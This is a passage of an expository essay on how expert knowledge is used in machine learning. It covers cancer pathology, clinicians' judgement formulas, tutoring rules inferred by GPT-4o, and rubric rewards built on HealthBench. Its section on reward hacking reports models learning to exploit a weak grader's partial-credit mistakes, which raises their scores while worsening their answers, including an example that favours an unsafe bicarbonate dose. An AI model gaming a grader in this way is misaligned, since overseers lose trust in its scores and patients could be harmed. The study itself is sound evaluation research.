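Pathologists in Augsburg had described a similar pattern without using a network, in tumours where cancer cells directly touch fat cells with no connective tissue or inflammation in between. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) compared the two patterns in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. They found direct contact in about two thirds of the 175 published patches that showed the network's pattern, including all 25 of the most typical ones, and in none of the 125 patches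 without it.

The pathologists' definition may be more useful than the network's pattern. Reitsam and colleagues looked at 138 cancers from an American archive in which the cancer cells did not touch fat. Of these, 45 still showed the network's pattern because cancer cells lay close to fat, but these patients did not have significantly worse survival than the rest. The group is small, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect. But if direct contact is what matters, the network's pattern roughly located the relevant feature, which the pathologists then defined more precisely.

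Later studies also link direct contact between tumour and fat to a worse prognosis. *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026), which covers more than 4,000 patients in four international cohorts, found that this contact was more common in tumours that a network had rated high-risk. A meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (2026), concludes that it predicts a worse outcome. But all the studies in the meta-analysis are retrospective, so differences in treatment may have affected the results. In 2024, Reitsam and colleagues knew of no tissue feature first discovered by deep learning that pathologists had adopted in routine practice.

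### The bitter lesson and a reply

These results seem to support the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have been the most effective "by a large margin". Researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay the same, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so a general method that can use more of it eventually outperforms one that relies on human knowledge.

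In the collision experiment, the physicists' variables greatly improved shallow networks but became almost unnecessary once faster processors and better training methods made deep networks practical.

*The Bittersweet Lesson* notes that Sutton's essay has drawn positive and negative reactions. One reply is that the argument assumes plenty of data that resemble the conditions in which the model will be used. Extra computation can help a network find more patterns in its training data, but it cannot show which of them will hold elsewhere.

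Simulated collisions meet this condition almost perfectly. The simulator can generate labelled examples by computation alone, and Baldi and colleagues published 11 million of them for the Higgs task. Their 500,000 test collisions came from the same simulator, so the training and test data followed the same distribution. Real collisions are a harder test because they can differ from the simulation.

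Most hospital datasets meet neither part of the condition. Wulczyn and colleagues had 912 cancer deaths in their training data and could not generate more cases, and both of their test sets came from the same institution as the training set. A network can perform much worse on patients from other institutions. In *Histopathology images predict multi-omics aberrations and prognoses in colorectal cancer patients*, Tsai, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict how long patients with early colorectal cancer would live without the disease progressing. Its concordance index (the probability of correctly ranking two patients, where 0.5 is guessing) was 0.88 on held-out patients from the same archive and 0.60 on patients from two other American studies. Some of the patterns a network learns from one archive may fail on another, like the invisible image patterns that stopped predicting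 disease when the image quality changed.

Expert knowledge can still make up for some of the missing data. Wulczyn and colleagues gave their network no list of features, but they first used a separate model, trained on pathologists' outlines, to locate the tumour on each slide. This worked substantially better than giving the network all the tissue.

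## Experts' stated rules and the rules their decisions reveal

Masks, concept lists and expected signs all require someone to say which features matter. Polanyi doubted that experts can fully do this, and later psychologists gave reasons to agree. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed the evidence and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher-order mental processes. People can fail to notice what influenced them, or notice it without realising that it affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people explain a decision, they mostly judge which causes would be plausible.

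On this account, a dermatologist who explains why a mole worried her might name its irregular border because textbooks list irregular borders, even if something else caught her eye. Her report could still be right, since plausible causes are often the real ones. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1984 that verbal reports are useful data when researchers combine them with other evidence. The obvious evidence to add is the expert's decisions.

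### Formulas fitted to clinicians' judgements

Researchers can estimate an expert's rule from past decisions, without asking for it. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated the same 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic. All the patients were either psychotic or neurotic, and the psychologists saw only the patients' scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the ratings from 11 of these scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

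He then measured how well the ratings and the formulas correlated with the diagnoses.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula fitted to a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 | 0.35 |
| Formula fitted to the average rating | 0.33 |
| Simple formula derived from diagnoses | 0.44 |
| Best linear formula for these patients | 0.46 |

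The typical formula diagnosed slightly better than the psychologist it copied. This also held when Goldberg fitted the formulas to a small set of patients and tested them on the rest.

An equation from earlier research on judgement explains why:

psychologist's accuracy = G × R × S + nonlinear part

formula's accuracy = G × R

R is the accuracy of the best linear formula, 0.46. G measures how closely the psychologist's formula agrees with the best one, and was 0.68 for a typical psychologist. S measures how closely the psychologist's ratings follow their own formula, and was 0.77. The formula's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Multiplying by 0.77 lowers this to 0.24, and the nonlinear part, which covers valid judgements that a linear formula cannot express, adds back a little under 0.05. (The figures are averages over 29 people, so they do not multiply out exactly.)

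Copying a psychologist with a formula thus removes the effect of S, because the formula always rates the same patient the same way, while a tired or distracted psychologist may not. It leaves G unchanged, because if the psychologist always gives too much weight to one score, the formula will too. If G had been 1, the formula would have reached 0.46, so the wrong weights lowered the result by 0.15, about five times the gain from consistency.

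Averaging the 29 psychologists' judgments did not solve this either. It raised S from 0.77 to 0.89 but G only from 0.68 to 0.72. If each psychologist had made different mistakes in weighting the scores, averaging would have largely cancelled them out, so most of the mistakes must have been shared. The scores did contain the information, since a formula that simply added three of them and subtracted two reached 0.44, but finding that formula required the diagnoses.

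### Rules inferred from tutors' replies

A linear formula needs cues already converted to numbers, but a language model can read experts' decisions in their original form. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to infer the rules of expert maths tutors.

The study started with 700 excerpts of online lessons for young children, each ending with a pupil's mistake. A novice tutor had replied to each mistake, and earlier researchers had asked experts what they would have said instead. In one excerpt, a pupil thinks that Mike has 10 cookies left after eating 3 of his 4. The novice calls this a good try and awards a point. The expert also praises the attempt but then suggests drawing four cookies and erasing three.

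Cho and colleagues prompted GPT-4o in three ways to extract the experts' thinking process. The first prompt included no conversations, so GPT-4o had to rely on its training. The second included 320 conversations, with both replies to each mistake. The third also required GPT-4o to state the rules in exactly three steps.

The three steps matched the format of a framework that the earlier researchers had built from interviews with four expert tutors. In that framework, a tutor identifies the type of error, chooses a strategy and identifies the intention behind the strategy, with 7 to 11 options at each step. GPT-4o's free-format rules had eight steps, such as acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt.

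The researchers then gave people with no experience of tutoring maths either one of these guides or no guide. The analysis covered 456 of these novices, who each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell short of the experts', with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Guidance | Gap to the experts |
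|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.13 to 1.56) |
| Inferred without conversations | 0.48 (−0.24 to 1.21) |
| Inferred from conversations, three steps | 0.46 (−0.25 to 1.18) |
| Framework from interviews | 0.43 (−0.28 to 1.13) |
| Inferred from conversations, free format | −0.09 (−0.78 to 0.61) |

The gap was 0.52 points smaller with the free-format rules than with the interview framework, a statistically significant difference. Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi, since the model seems to have found knowledge that the experts could not put into words.

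GPT-4o's free-format rules made replies significantly more caring than the interview framework did, but not significantly more useful. About 60% of replies written with these rules opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", as the rules advise. The interviewed experts' framework also included encouragement, but only as one of many options. When GPT-4o also had to use three steps, its rules did no better than the experts'. A novice may simply find eight plain instructions easier to follow than a menu of 29 options.

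In another experiment, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself. General tips from a college tutoring website led to about the same overall score as the inferred rules. The tips scored higher on caring, and the rules scored 0.40 points higher on usefulness, so the rules contained something specific to teaching maths.

GPT-4o's replies with the inferred rules also scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies. Either the rules made GPT-4o a better tutor than the experts, or the score measures something other than good tutoring. Experienced tutors ranked a sample of replies much as GPT-4o did (a correlation of 0.71 overall, but 0.54 for usefulness), and models from two other companies gave similar results when they scored the replies. However, nobody measured whether pupils learned more.

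The study also does not show that these are the rules the experts follow. A stricter test would use the rules to predict what experts say about new mistakes. Even that might not settle the question, because similar actions can come from different reasoning, as Yuan (2026) points out in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*.

It also doesn't test whether the rules pass on errors that the experts share. GPT-4o infers the rules from patterns in the experts' replies, so it could turn a shared bad habit into a rule. If the experts all explained the answer too soon, the inferred rules might lead novices to do the same. Goldberg could detect shared errors because he had the patients' diagnoses. The equivalent here would be something like the pupils' later test results.

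### Physicians' criteria as a reward

Developers of language models now use experts' stated criteria on a much larger scale. In 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric, a list of criteria for judging an answer. The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria in all, each worth between −10 and 10 points, and another language model checks which ones an answer meets.

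A rubric can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several answers to a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) used HealthBench's rubrics for this, scoring each answer by dividing the points it earned by the total positive points available.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, mostly used rubrics that language models had written from reference answers. One version of their reward is

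Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a listed pitfall counts for 0.9.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has seven criteria with a total weight of 5.3:

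| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 |
| Says the values call for caution | 0.3 |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 |

Suppose a short answer recommends 150 units and explains that a full correction would be risky. It meets three criteria and scores 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. A long answer cites all the blood values, urges caution, works through the formula and then recommends the full 780 units. It scores 2.0/5.3, or 0.38. But a careless grader might also give the long answer the 0.7 for showing the calculation, although that answer never mentions a lower dose. Its score would then rise to 0.51, and training would favour an answer that recommends five times the safe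 dose.

The rubrics did raise scores. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on part of HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 other conversations from the same dataset. The rubric rows use their best-performing version of the reward, in which the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score.

| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4 |
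| Overall score without a rubric | 23.9 |
| Overall score by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubrics written by a language model without reference answers | 32.0 |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8 |
| Rubrics written by a language model from reference answers | 35.9 |

Criteria that a language model extracted from good answers worked about as well as criteria that physicians wrote, even though the test used physicians' rubrics. So for this purpose, it seems to matter little whether experts state their criteria or a model infers them from answers that experts approved.

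In the main experiments, rewards with rubrics improved scores over a reward without rubrics by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on a set of multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini graded answers both during training and in the HealthBench test, so some of the larger gain could come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. This is less of a concern for the smaller gain, because multiple-choice questions have fixed answers.

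A rubric influences reliance only indirectly, because the grader sees the answer but not how the model arrived at it. A model that recommends 150 units earns the point whether it used this patient's blood values or defaulted to a common dose. Criteria such as "uses the patient's weight" reward mentioning a cue, even if the recommendation doesn't depend on it. To measure reliance, one would change the patient's values and see whether the recommended dose changes appropriately. Unlike a rubric, a gradient penalty acts directly on the model's sensitivity to its inputs.

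### Higher scores without better answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models trained on rubrics really improve. They trained small models on medical and scientific questions using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one. A panel of three more capable models then checked the grading against the same rubrics.

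The model increasingly learned to exploit the weak grader's mistakes. Early in medical training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the credit the model had gained since the previous check, and by the end it rejected 65%. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, like the bicarbonate answer that never mentions a lower dose.

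Better checking can reduce such mistakes. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports improvements on medical tasks from adapting the rubrics and explicitly checking that an answer contains the required information.

But accurate grading doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from the original model and from a version given medical training with the stronger grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging overall quality without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

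The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of failure as overfitting to a rubric that only approximates the real criteria.

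Physicians did not write the rubrics in this experiment, and the judges without rubrics were also language models, so the figures may not carry over exactly to expert criteria. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison on HealthBench, even though it is better balanced, with 22.5% of its weight on errors and unwanted content.

### Agreement among physicians

If physicians disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, a model trained on that criterion receives an unclear signal. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Almost every case had two physicians judging the same answer by the same criterion, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases. They said that the answer met the criterion 77% of the time. Two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree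 in about 35% of cases, so the physicians agreed more often than they would by chance, but not by a wide margin.

Little of this disagreement arose because some physicians were stricter than others. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements and differences between criteria for 15.8%, which leaves 81.8% specific to the case. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Clearer questions would therefore probably reduce disagreement more than resolving the medical uncertainty would. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The rest could reflect differences in the physicians' policies or the day-to-day inconsistency that Goldberg's formulas removed. We can't tell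 which, because no physician judged the same case twice.

Even agreement would not prove that the judgements are correct. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, looked at 5,105 cases in which two clinicians and GPT-4.1, HealthBench's grader, had judged whether an answer was factually correct. All three agreed in 66.2% of cases. Even if they were right in all of those, the agreement figures fit very different accuracies. If GPT-4.1 was also right in all the other cases, its accuracy was 100% and the clinicians' was 78.5%. If it was wrong in all the others, its accuracy was 66.2% and theirs was 87.6%. The true accuracies could be lower still if all three sometimes made the same mistake.

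Kaul and Khurshid also found a gap between what clinicians write and what they do. In HealthBench Professional, a later version with 525 conversations, about 86% of the criteria about clinical facts or decisions follow a passage in a guideline or similar document. Large studies of practice suggest that doctors follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. The comparison is rough, because some of the departures in practice are errors, and a doctor can state a fact correctly without acting on it. But we would expect such a gap if clinicians fall back on the textbook answer when they write criteria, much as Nisbett and Wilson's account predicts.

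Doctors are sometimes right to depart from guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman whose heart drug, diltiazem, was causing swelling. The furosemide she was taking for the swelling was lowering her potassium. Her physician replaced the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and the treatment worked. When Kaul and Khurshid gave the case to OpenEvidence, a medical AI service that cites guidelines, it recommended more furosemide. A rubric built only from guidelines could reward that answer.

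Others want rubrics to follow guidelines more closely. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no clear evidence for its choice and weighting of criteria, and proposes generating rubrics from guidelines automatically. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarises a critique by Mutisya and colleagues, who say that HealthBench neglects tropical diseases and assumes Western clinical practice. They also propose using guidelines, including Kenyan and South African ones. Using guidelines would fill some of the gaps left by the people who wrote the criteria, but it would keep any mistakes in the guidelines.

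Kaul and Khurshid would rather train and test medical models on what happened to real patients after treatment. This could expose errors that experts and guidelines share, as the diagnoses did in Goldberg's work. But these records would need careful handling, because the pneumonia models were also trained on real outcomes, and they predicted lower risk for patients with asthma.
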